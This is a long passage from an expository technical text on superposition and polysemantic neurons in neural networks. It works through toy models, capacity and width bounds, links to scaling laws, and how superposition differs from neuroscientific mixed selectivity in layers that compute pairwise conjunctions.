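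If the neuron instead carried only f₁, and f₂ were always read as 0, the total squared error would be p, compared with 2p² for the shared neuron, so sharing is better when p is below ½. Reading f₂ as its average value is a fairer comparison. This lowers the error to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below one third. For features present on one input in a hundred, the shared neuron's error is still about fifty times smaller.

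### Directions, interference and capacity

The general case has d features and m neurons, with d larger than m. The neurons' activity is h = Wf, where f lists the strengths of the features and W is a table of weights with one row per neuron and one column per feature. Column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. In the one-neuron example, W is (1, −1).

To read feature i, a decoder projects the activity onto a readout direction vᵢ:

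vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the decoder reads each feature along that feature's own direction, and all directions have length 1, the signal is fᵢ and the interference depends on the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ.

A better choice of readout direction can remove some interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the example of "cat" and "happy" stored along two directions that are not at right angles. A decoder can still recover both perfectly if it reads "cat" along a direction at right angles to the one that stores "happy", and reads "happy" along a direction at right angles to the one that stores "cat". The overlap that has to be small is between one feature's readout direction and the directions that store the other features.

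When a layer represents d features with m neurons and d is greater than m, some interference between features is unavoidable. If the feature directions have length 1, the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs is at least d(d − m)/m, and at least one pair must overlap by at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). When d is much larger than m, this minimum overlap is close to 1/√m, or about 0.03 for a layer of 1,000 neurons. For any fixed limit on overlap above zero, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But the interference adds up when many features are active together.

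*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself and calls this the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including feature i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the one-neuron example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or ½. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity feature dimensionality. Capacity describes only how the feature directions are arranged, not whether any decoder can recover the features.

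Three features in two dimensions show that a ReLU decoder can fail to recover features exactly even when the activity determines them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colour as its example. Red, green and blue point in three directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair overlaps by −½ and each colour has a capacity of ⅔. If only red is present, at strength t, the projections onto the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so it recovers red exactly. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so the decoder detects the right colours at half their strength. If all three are equally strong, they cancel, giving the same activity as black. A dark red and a salmon pink can also fall on the same point, and then no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two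 colours are ever present, every point corresponds to only one mixture.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network, so they built a network in which they could see it. They generated artificial data in which each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features into h = Wf and then tries to reconstruct them as

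f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where Wᵀ reads each feature along its own direction and b is a list of constants, called biases, one for each feature. Training minimises the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Nothing in this loss rewards or penalises overlap directly.

They trained networks with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the final ReLU always represented the five most important features and ignored the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same when all features were active on every input. As the features became sparser, it also represented less important ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in the one-neuron example. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions.

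The loss explains the difference. For the version without the ReLU, it behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature, and the second rises with every overlap, positive or negative. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. If the network has a ReLU and only one feature is active, at full strength, the second sum becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps add nothing to this sum, and a slightly negative bias also removes the contribution of small positive ones.

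Sparsity matters because sparse features are rarely active together. If 20 features are each active on 1% of inputs, about 91% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active half the time, almost every input has several, and the interference between them adds up.

#### Dropped, dedicated or shared

Importance and sparsity together determine whether and how a network represents a feature. Elhage and colleagues studied this with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The network could ignore one of the features or store both in opposite directions. For each combination of importance and sparsity, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The solution the networks learned changed abruptly at certain boundaries, and they call this a phase change.

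For weights of 1 or −1 and no bias, a short calculation shows when storing a second feature is better than ignoring it. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let I be the importance of the second feature, at most 1. Ignoring the second feature gives an average loss of Ip/3. Storing both gives no loss unless both are active, in which case the decoder's error on each equals the strength of the weaker one. The average loss is then (1 + I)p²/6, so storing both is better when p is below 2I/(1 + I). For example, a feature a tenth as important as its partner is worth storing only if each is active on fewer than about 18% of inputs.

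Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who replicated the results, found another solution when both features are important and often active. In that solution both weights are about 0.7, so the features share one direction with the same sign and are indistinguishable to the network. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the boundaries are quite different with other activation functions.

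*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* studies the same choice with a simpler, quadratic model. Depending on a feature's importance, the model ignores it, gives it its own dimension or, in some cases, lets it share one. Shi and colleagues explain that sharing is optimal in this model only if a feature's average fourth power exceeds three times the square of its variance. For a feature that is usually 0 but takes the values 1 and −1 equally often on a share p of inputs, the average fourth power is 1/p times the squared variance, so sharing can be optimal only if p is below a third. The threshold is specific to that model's loss, but it shows that sharing depends on how extreme a feature's values are relative to their usual spread, and sparsity is one way to make them extreme.

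#### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two hidden dimensions, so each feature's direction can be plotted as a point in a plane. They gave the features different importances and trained the network at three levels of sparsity. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two opposite pairs and did not represent the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

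In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two features. Each feature has a capacity of 2/5, and the five capacities add up to the two available dimensions. The ReLU removes the negative interference, but removing the neighbours' positive interference requires a negative bias, which also weakens the signal. Longer directions can compensate for this. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength is read as 1 and its neighbours as 0. A feature at half strength is then read as 0.28, so representing the fifth feature still makes the network's readings less accurate.

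The pentagon depends on the features being similar. In a version with five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, Elhage and colleagues made one of them rarer. The other four moved towards it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

Features in larger networks also formed small, regular groups. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, capacities clustered at fractions such as ¾, ⅔, ½ and ⅖. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that when the capacities in the toy model use up all the dimensions, the features separate into groups that don't interfere with one another. A feature's capacity is then its group's number of dimensions divided by its number of features, which gives ¾ for four features in three dimensions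 and ⅖ for the pentagon's five features in two. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model.

#### When features are related

These calculations treat features as independent and interference as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words in pieces of internet text. Words that tend to occur together had directions that overlapped positively, so each strengthened the other's signal when both were present. The networks still needed the ReLU to prevent false detections.

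Ivanov and colleagues similarly distinguish two reasons for overlap. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share dimensions only because they almost never occur together, while the days of the week might share them because the network uses their order. The formula for capacity counts both kinds of overlap as a loss, although the second may be useful. Superposition directly explains the first kind, but the second needs a further explanation.

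### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

We can learn little about neurons from the pentagon because the network's hidden layer is linear, so its axes are arbitrary. The same network could have a hidden unit that responds to four features or to all five, depending on how the pentagon is rotated.

Elhage and colleagues studied neurons by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wf). The ReLU fixes the axes, so each weight in W measures how strongly one feature drives one neuron. They trained this version with ten features and five neurons, making each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Because small networks were hard to train, they trained 1,000 for each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. The table shows how the neurons divided between monosemantic ones, which represent a single feature, and polysemantic ones, which represent several.

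| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron responds to four features.

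The second row shows how two neurons can represent three features. In idealised form, feature A has the weights (1, 1), feature B has (1, −1) and feature C has (−1, 1). After the ReLU, A alone activates both neurons, B alone activates only the first and C alone activates only the second. The output layer uses the same weights, with a bias of −1 for A. The three outputs are 1, 0 and 0 when A occurs alone, and 0, 1 and 0 when B occurs alone. Each neuron responds to two features, yet the network recovers any feature that occurs alone. If B and C occur together, both neurons are inactive and the network recovers neither feature.

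Elhage and colleagues argue that their theory explains why some neurons are monosemantic and others polysemantic. This experiment supports that claim more directly than the pentagon does, because both kinds appear in one layer and changing only the sparsity of the data changes the balance between them. But they acknowledge a significant weakness, which is that the network doesn't use its hidden ReLU to compute anything useful. When they gave the hidden layer its own biases, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. They therefore trained other networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which is impossible without the ReLU, and found the same shift from monosemantic to polysemantic neurons.

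In those networks, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for several others. The main feature would cause nearly all of such a neuron's strongest responses, and the other features would show up only among its weaker ones. Similarly, a neuron in a language model can seem to detect a single feature until researchers examine more of its responses.

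### How wide a layer has to be

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a layer can support. Since the 2000s, mathematicians have studied a closely related problem called compressed sensing, which is to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums. If at most k of the d features are active at once, the width the layer needs depends heavily on the decoder.

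Of the decoders considered here, the one that needs the fewest neurons solves an optimisation problem for each input to find, among all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed activity, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Garg and colleagues restate the classical result that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough for this method to recover every combination of up to k active features exactly. This requires noiseless activity and feature directions with suitable properties, which random directions have with high probability. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011) prove in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* that no method can improve on this order of width if it must also tolerate inputs that are only approximately sparse.

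A neuron in the next layer takes a single weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot solve an optimisation problem to recover the features. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish storing features along directions from making them readable by a linear decoder. They ask how wide a layer must be for a single linear map to recover every combination of up to k active features out of d, with strengths between −1 and 1, to within an error of ε for each feature. They show that a width of order k² log d is enough and that, when k is small compared with d, a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary.

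A simple construction gives the sufficient width. Each feature gets its own direction of length 1 and is read along that direction, with all pairwise overlaps between directions below ε/k. With at most k features active, the total interference stays below ε. The largest overlap among d random directions in m dimensions is about √(log d/m), so keeping it below ε/k requires a width of about k² log d/ε².

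It is harder to prove that no other design does much better, because readout directions can differ from feature directions. Garg and colleagues consider the table of overlaps between every readout direction and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most m, the number of neurons in the layer, and a low-rank table with such a diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. They use this to show that if the layer is too narrow, some feature has at least 2k others that each interfere with it by more than ε/k. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, so an input that activates those k pushes the error above ε.

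With k = 10 active features out of d = 1,000,000, k log(d/k) is about 115 and k² log d is about 1,380, using natural logarithms and ignoring the theorems' unspecified constants. Doubling k roughly doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

#### What a ReLU adds

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear decoder does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. Their theorem requires the decoder to succeed on every combination of active features. The ReLU in the one-neuron example doesn't meet this requirement, because it fails whenever f₁ and f₂ occur together. It still raised R² from one half to nearly 1 because R² averages over inputs, and f₁ and f₂ rarely occur together.

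Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the ReLU decoder of the toy model under both standards. They simplify the task by making each feature either 0 or 1 and asking only which features are active. If features are active at random and their directions are spread evenly enough, the decoder identifies all the active ones with high probability when their expected number is at most of order m/log d. If the decoder has to succeed on every combination of active features, random directions allow only about √(m/log d) of them. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, again ignoring constants, these limits are roughly 700 and 27 active features. Under the stricter standard, the width needed is of order k² log d, which agrees with Garg and colleagues.

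#### Why the number of features isn't really exponential

For a fixed number of active features, all these results allow the number of stored features to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is misleading if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, because adding features then also increases the number active at once. Replacing k with pd in the compressed-sensing result gives a width of order d × p × log(1/p), so the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 22 features per neuron if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and about 145 if each is active on 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues treat such figures as an upper limit on superposition because the toy model's decoder is weaker than sparse optimisation.

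These guarantees all apply to a decoder designed for known directions. They show that a layer of a given width could store the features, but not that training would arrange them suitably or that a researcher could find the directions afterwards. They also cover only storage, and computing new features from stored ones has separate requirements.

### Superposition and scaling laws

The prediction loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that superposition is an important reason for this. They modified the toy model so that features differ in how often they occur, and varied the number of hidden dimensions m.

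They controlled superposition separately from the data by changing the weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights towards zero. Positive weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and ignored the rest. Negative weight decay pushed each feature's direction towards a length of 1, which led to what they call strong superposition, in which the network represented nearly all features with overlapping directions.

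With weak superposition, the loss came almost entirely from the ignored features and was proportional to their total frequency. It followed a power law only if the frequencies did. If the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss falls approximately as 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the number of dimensions. With strong superposition, every feature is represented and the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions is 1/m, and the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns. It fell faster when the frequencies dropped off steeply.

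Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. They treated tokens as the features and studied the language model head, the final table of weights that converts activity into a score for each possible next token. More than 50,000 tokens have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions, so their directions must overlap. The loss fell with width m approximately as 1/m^0.91. The exponent, 0.91 ± 0.04, is close to the toy model's prediction of 1. Token frequencies were also within the range for which the toy model makes that prediction.

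Treating tokens as the features makes this test possible but limits what it can show. Each token has a known direction and a measurable frequency, and tokens outnumber dimensions in every model. These properties are not known for the kinds of feature that polysemantic neurons seem to respond to, such as academic citations or text in Korean. The activity that the head reads also has no privileged basis, so overlap there doesn't explain the responses of individual neurons. Shi and colleagues note that the matching exponent does not show what causes the loss to scale in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or feature statistics change.

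### A definition without neurons

Elhage and colleagues define superposition geometrically. A layer that represents features as directions is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible, which happens when the directions outnumber the dimensions. Meeting this definition doesn't guarantee that the network can recover the features. In a solution McGrath found, two features share one dimension, which satisfies the definition, but they point the same way and the network can't recover either of them.

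Shi and colleagues instead use a definition from Prieto and colleagues that sets two conditions for a group of features:

- Each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the group.
- A single decoder recovers every feature in the group with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

Neither condition is about how neurons respond. If a layer's feature directions are at right angles, rotating the layer can make its neurons polysemantic, but the directions stay at right angles, so the layer is still not in superposition.

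Whether features are in superposition can depend on which decoders count. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two features in the one-neuron example are in superposition if each is present on less than about 4.8% of inputs, because the ReLU decoder then meets the required R². If only linear decoders count, they are not in superposition at any tolerance below one half. Shi and colleagues call this case nonlinear superposition. They add that a low score for a linear probe (a linear decoder trained to detect a feature) therefore doesn't prove that the feature is absent.

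The two conditions can also hold when there are fewer features than neurons, for example if two features overlap in a layer of a hundred neurons. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the number of features a decoder can recover per dimension. It is 2 for the one-neuron example with a ReLU decoder and rare features, and 0 with a linear decoder and the same tolerance. Only a packing degree above 1 shows that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers can calculate it in a toy model because they know every feature and its direction, but in a trained network they first have to estimate both.

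## How one layer can do either, both or neither

The packing degree measures how many features a layer stores relative to its number of dimensions. The case for mixed selectivity is based on how the dimensionality of a population's responses compares with the number of variables in a task. "Dimension" refers to a different number in each comparison, and a layer can score high on one and low on the other.

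### Three numbers behind one word

People discussing a layer's "dimension" can confuse its width, the number of features on the analyst's list and the representational dimensionality of its responses. Representational dimensionality can't exceed either the width or one less than the number of conditions, but the number of features can exceed both.

A population's width, the number of features it represents and its dimensionality can differ widely. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from 376 neurons while monkeys learned to predict a reward from a colour (blue or green) and a shape (square or diamond). The recorded population has a width of 376 and represents two features, or three if the combination that signals a reward counts as a feature. Its dimensionality across the four conditions is at most three. In a smaller example from *Neural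 population coding*, the responses of two neurons with linear mixed selectivity all lie on one line, so the width is two and the dimensionality is one.

Researchers can also get dimensionalities that differ by one for the same responses, depending on how they count. For example, the figure of 24 for the monkey recordings includes one for the readout's threshold. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* counts from the origin, so two vectors are two-dimensional if neither is a multiple of the other, even though their end points lie on a line. All counts below include only the axes along which the points differ, not the threshold.

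### Four layers

Nonlinear mixing and superposition are separate properties, and a layer can have either one, both or neither.

| | No superposition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| **No nonlinear mixing** | Two features at right angles, rotated over two neurons (width 2, 2 features, dimensionality 2) | h = f₁ − f₂ in one neuron (width 1, 2 features, dimensionality 1) |
| **Nonlinear mixing** | S, C and S×C in three neurons (width 3, 3 features, dimensionality 3) | 1,000 neurons that detect pairs among 100 features (width 1,000, 4,950 pairs, dimensionality up to 1,000) |

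A layer with neither nonlinear mixed selectivity nor superposition can still have neurons that respond to more than one feature. Shi and colleagues start with two features that each have their own neuron and rotate the code by 45 degrees. One neuron then responds as (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the other as (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, and both features can be recovered exactly. Adding the two responses and dividing by √2 gives f₁, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives f₂.

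This depends on the neurons being linear. The first neuron's responses to neither feature, f₁ alone, f₂ alone and both are 0, 0.71, −0.71 and 0. A ReLU would change the −0.71 to 0, so the neuron would respond only when f₁ is present without f₂, which is nonlinear mixed selectivity. The dimensionality would still be two, because it can't exceed the number of neurons, so nonlinear mixing could raise it only in a layer with more neurons.

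The layer with neurons for S, C and S×C has three dimensions, which is enough for its responses to form a tetrahedron. Each feature has its own neuron, so reading out one feature never picks up another.

The neuron h = f₁ − f₂ has linear mixed selectivity because its response is a weighted sum of the two features. It still stores both features in one dimension if they are rare. A unit in the next layer that applies a ReLU to h responds only when f₁ is present and f₂ is absent, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity over the four combinations of the features.

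A layer can be in superposition even if every neuron has pure selectivity. Ivanov and colleagues describe three neurons that represent five features: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. Rock, paper and scissors point in three directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of the first two neurons. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along the third. A neuroscientist would see two variables, the hand sign and the coin, and each neuron responds to only one of them.

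This example also shows a weakness in counting features. Suppose every input contains exactly one hand sign and one side of the coin. A linear decoder can then recover all five features without error. To detect rock, for example, it projects the activity onto the direction for rock, multiplies by ⅔ and adds ⅓, which gives 1 for rock and 0 for paper and scissors. The packing degree is 5/3, but the layer has compressed nothing, because the five values vary along only three dimensions. The sign must be scissors if it is neither rock nor paper, and the coin must be tails if it is not heads.

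### A layer that does both

The layer with both properties is a hypothetical example. Its input has 100 features, each either 0 or 1, and exactly two are active at a time, so there are 4,950 possible inputs. Each of 1,000 neurons adds up the values of a random fifth of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A neuron therefore outputs 1 if both active features are among its inputs, and 0 otherwise.

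About 40 neurons receive input from both members of any given pair, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40. To detect the pair, a readout averages the responses of these 40 neurons:

| Active features | Responding neurons among the 40 | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair | 40 | 1 |
| One member and an unrelated feature | about 8 | about 0.2 |
| Two unrelated features | 1 or 2 | about 0.04 |

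In the middle row, a neuron responds only if the unrelated feature is also one of its inputs, which has a one-in-five chance. The averages vary from pair to pair, but a readout threshold of 0.75 leaves a wide enough margin that, for almost any random choice of connections, the readout is correct for all 4,950 pairs on all 4,950 inputs.

The layer has the properties that the argument for mixed selectivity requires. Every neuron mixes about 20 features nonlinearly, and each responds to a different set of about 190 pairs of features. The inputs span 99 dimensions, because their 100 values always add up to 2, but the layer's responses span up to 1,000.

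The extra dimensions allow new readouts. No weighted sum of the 100 inputs can detect when exactly one of two features, i and j, is active, because this is the XOR problem. In the larger layer, a readout can add the average response of the neurons that receive i but not j to the average response of those that receive j but not i. The result is about 0.2 if exactly one of the two features is active, 0 if both are and 0.08 if neither is. A threshold of 0.14 classifies roughly 97% or more of each kind of input correctly.

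The layer is also in superposition if each of the 4,950 pairs is a feature. A pair's direction is the pattern of the 40 or so neurons that respond to it. Two pairs with a common member share about eight of those neurons, so their directions overlap by about 0.2. Directions of pairs with no common member overlap by about 0.04. These overlaps cause the interference in a readout, so they match the numbers in the table.

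A layer with one neuron for every pair of features would have mixed selectivity without superposition. Its 4,950 neurons would have a dimensionality of 4,949, and its readouts would have no interference. Reducing the width to 1,000 introduces superposition and reduces the dimensionality by about four fifths. For a fixed set of conjunctions, more neurons let a readout perform more tasks, which is the benefit described by mixed selectivity, while fewer neurons represent more conjunctions per neuron, which is the benefit described by superposition.

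The readout works only when few features are active at once. If six features are active, the readout for a pair with only one active member averages 1.0, the same as for a pair whose members are the only two active features. Sparser connections reduce interference but require more neurons. If each neuron received input from a tenth of the features, interference would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but keeping about 40 neurons for each pair would take 4,000 neurons, four times as many as before.

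### All pairwise ANDs in theory

This illustration is a small version of a construction by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They study universal AND, a task in which a single ReLU layer has to make the conjunction of every pair of m features readable by a weighted sum. The features are binary and at most s are active at once. Each neuron sums a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, and the readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both features.

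Hänni and colleagues show that, for a fixed s, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² is enough to keep every readout's error below ε. Because of the factor 1/ε², halving the allowed error quadruples this width, just as halving the interference does in the illustration. The width depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, because each pair needs just enough neurons for its average to be reliable.

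The guarantee is asymptotic, and although its formula is logarithmic, it gives very large numbers of neurons at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron for each pair would take about 500 billion, so the formula requires fewer neurons only at widths far beyond any real layer. For 100 features it gives millions of neurons, many more than the 4,950 pairs. The small layer works with 1,000 neurons because exactly two features are active and the readout only has to classify, so an error of 0.2 is harmless.

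These widths assume that every feature has its own input. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron sums slightly inaccurate readings of many features, including inactive ones. Hänni and colleagues show that a width of order √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, is then enough.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random, normally distributed weights and no bias also makes every pairwise conjunction readable. The readout for a pair adds the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the others. If the weights have a variance of 1 and only the two features are active, the neurons whose weights agree in sign respond with 0.80 on average, because the weights reinforce each other, and the others respond with 0.33. If only one of the features is active, both groups have the same average and the difference is zero.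 Rescaling the difference gives a reading of 1 when both features are active.

The untrained connections in Rosenblatt's random layer therefore raise dimensionality, which lets a linear readout separate new patterns, and they also place many conjunctions in superposition. Both effects can occur without the network learning to use those conjunctions.

### Why computing costs more width than storing

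Recording which pair is active takes fewer neurons than computing it. Suppose another system has already identified which of the 4,950 pairs is active, and each pair is assigned a random pattern of +1 and −1 over 150 neurons. In more than nine out of ten random assignments, the overlap between any two patterns is less than half its maximum. A readout for each pair, with its threshold at half the maximum, then makes no mistakes.

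Producing these patterns from the 100 features is much harder, because each neuron would have to respond with +1 to a random half of the pairs. The pairs can be divided into two groups in 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ ways, but a neuron that compares a weighted sum of the 100 features with a threshold has too few weights to produce more than about 2⁷⁰⁰ of them.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a similar counting argument to prove a lower bound on network size. Their task is to compute a list of m′ conjunctions, each of two features, in a fixed order. A network architecture must be able to compute any such list with suitable weights, so different lists need different weights. A million conjunctions can be put in 1,000,000! orders, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A network with a single square weight matrix and one bit per weight would therefore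 need about 4,300 neurons.

In general, Adler and Shavit show that the weights must contain at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits to compute m′ conjunctions. With a constant number of square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight, the width must then be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). Storing the results takes a width of only about log m′, because only a few conjunctions are active at once. For a million conjunctions, ignoring constants, storing takes a width of about 20 and computing takes at least about 4,500. A layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n conjunctions, but it can store a number that grows exponentially with n.

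The bound also holds for a network that makes mistakes on a fixed share of inputs below one half. Shi and colleagues point out that this share refers only to inputs that activate one of the listed pairs. Otherwise a network that always answered "no" would be right on almost every input. The bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, so a network built for one particular list could be much smaller. Adler and Shavit note that their bounds are weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

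#### A construction close to the bound

Adler and Shavit also design a network that needs only on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons to compute m′ conjunctions, or about 20,000 for a million. Its inputs, hidden activity and outputs are all in superposition, and it computes every conjunction without error when at most two features are active. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons needed by something on the order of v × 2ᵛ × log m, where m is the number of input features. For ten active features, v × 2ᵛ alone is about 10,000.

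The design depends on how many conjunctions each input feature appears in, which Adler and Shavit call its feature influence. If each feature appears in only a few, each conjunction gets its own random group of neurons, which they call an output channel, and both features in the conjunction send their signals to that group. In the 100-feature illustration, every feature belongs to 99 pairs. If each pair had its own random group of 40 neurons, a single feature would send signals to about 98% of the layer, and almost every neuron would respond to almost every input.

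Adler and Shavit give each high-influence feature a random group of neurons that it uses for all its conjunctions. The neurons shared by two features' groups detect that pair. The 100-feature layer works this way.

#### Why the two results don't conflict

For 1,000 features, √m is about 32, while √(m′ log m′) for their 499,500 pairs is about 3,100. Hänni and colleagues' construction seems to beat Adler and Shavit's proven bound because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the tasks differ. Universal AND always covers every pair, so the weights don't have to specify the task, whereas Adler and Shavit's architecture must be able to compute whichever list of pairs it is given.

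The two results also count different resources. Hänni and colleagues count the layer's neurons but not its readouts, which contain the information about which pair is which. In the 100-feature illustration, the layer has about 20,000 input connections and its 4,950 readouts have about 198,000 more. A layer with one neuron per pair needs only 9,900 connections in total. Superposition therefore uses about a fifth as many neurons but about 22 times as many connections. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether neurons or connections are scarcer, and on how many of the readouts exist. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task in a one-layer model, treats the readouts as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that use a large share of the pairs.

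Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, count only the width of the stored code. They store m features along random directions, with k active at once, and give each pair its own threshold unit that reads the stored code directly. When k is small compared with m, the width needed is between 2 and 16 times k log m. The factor is 2 if the threshold is optimised and all outputs must be correct with high probability. It is 16 if the threshold is fixed halfway between the readings for one and two active members and the expected number of errors must be close to zero. Keeping the expected number of errors close to zero is the stricter requirement because different units read the same features, so a single unlucky input can cause many errors at once.

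For ten active features out of a million, Li and colleagues' formulas give widths between about 1,400 and 2,600. The widths can be this small because each of the 500 billion pairs has its own output unit, so only the input features are in superposition. The stored code is also linear, so the output units, which apply a threshold to a weighted sum, can compute AND but not XOR.

#### Computing in several steps

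Computation over many layers is more demanding because errors in earlier layers affect later ones. The case for mixed selectivity requires only that a linear readout with a threshold can detect each feature. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each meet this standard even when no ReLU layer applied to the activity makes their conjunction detectable in the same way. The readings can fall so close to the threshold that no layer can combine them reliably. Hänni and colleagues therefore require each reading to be within a small error of 0 or 1.

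They also insert extra layers that clean up the errors between steps, and estimate that a network of width d can then emulate a circuit of about d^1.5 binary features per step. Adler and Shavit's design, which removes the errors completely, handles nearly d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher figure to the threshold that follows each stage. Shi and colleagues doubt that exactness alone explains the difference, because any reading with an error below one half also becomes exact after a threshold. They point instead to differences in the tasks, the depth and the inputs on which each guarantee holds.

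These constructions do not show that training would find such a solution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a layer of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. When they minimised the squared error, the network computed only half the features. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Its error was 26 times lower than that of the best solution they considered without superposition.

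Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare this code to the random groups of Hänni and colleagues. In the trained network's task, however, each output depended on one feature rather than a pair. The network's neurons add positive features almost linearly and depart from additivity mainly when one feature is positive and another negative. Nonlinear mixing in this network is thus mostly a side effect of features sharing neurons, whereas the AND layer needs it to do its task.

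### Whether conjunctions count as features

How the 100-feature layer is classified depends on what counts as a feature. If only the 100 inputs count, the layer has ten neurons per feature and shows mixed selectivity without superposition. If the 4,950 pairs are the features, it has almost five features per neuron. Both descriptions fit the same points in activity space.

A linear readout can perform 14 groupings of the tetrahedron's corners, besides the two that put all four corners in the same group. All 14 are weighted sums of S, C and S×C plus a constant. Apart from the constant, their values across the four conditions span only three dimensions, so a linear decoder can recover them all without interference, like the five features of the hand game and the coin. If each grouping counted as a separate feature, three neurons would represent 14 features, and almost any layer with diverse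 nonlinear mixing would be in superposition.

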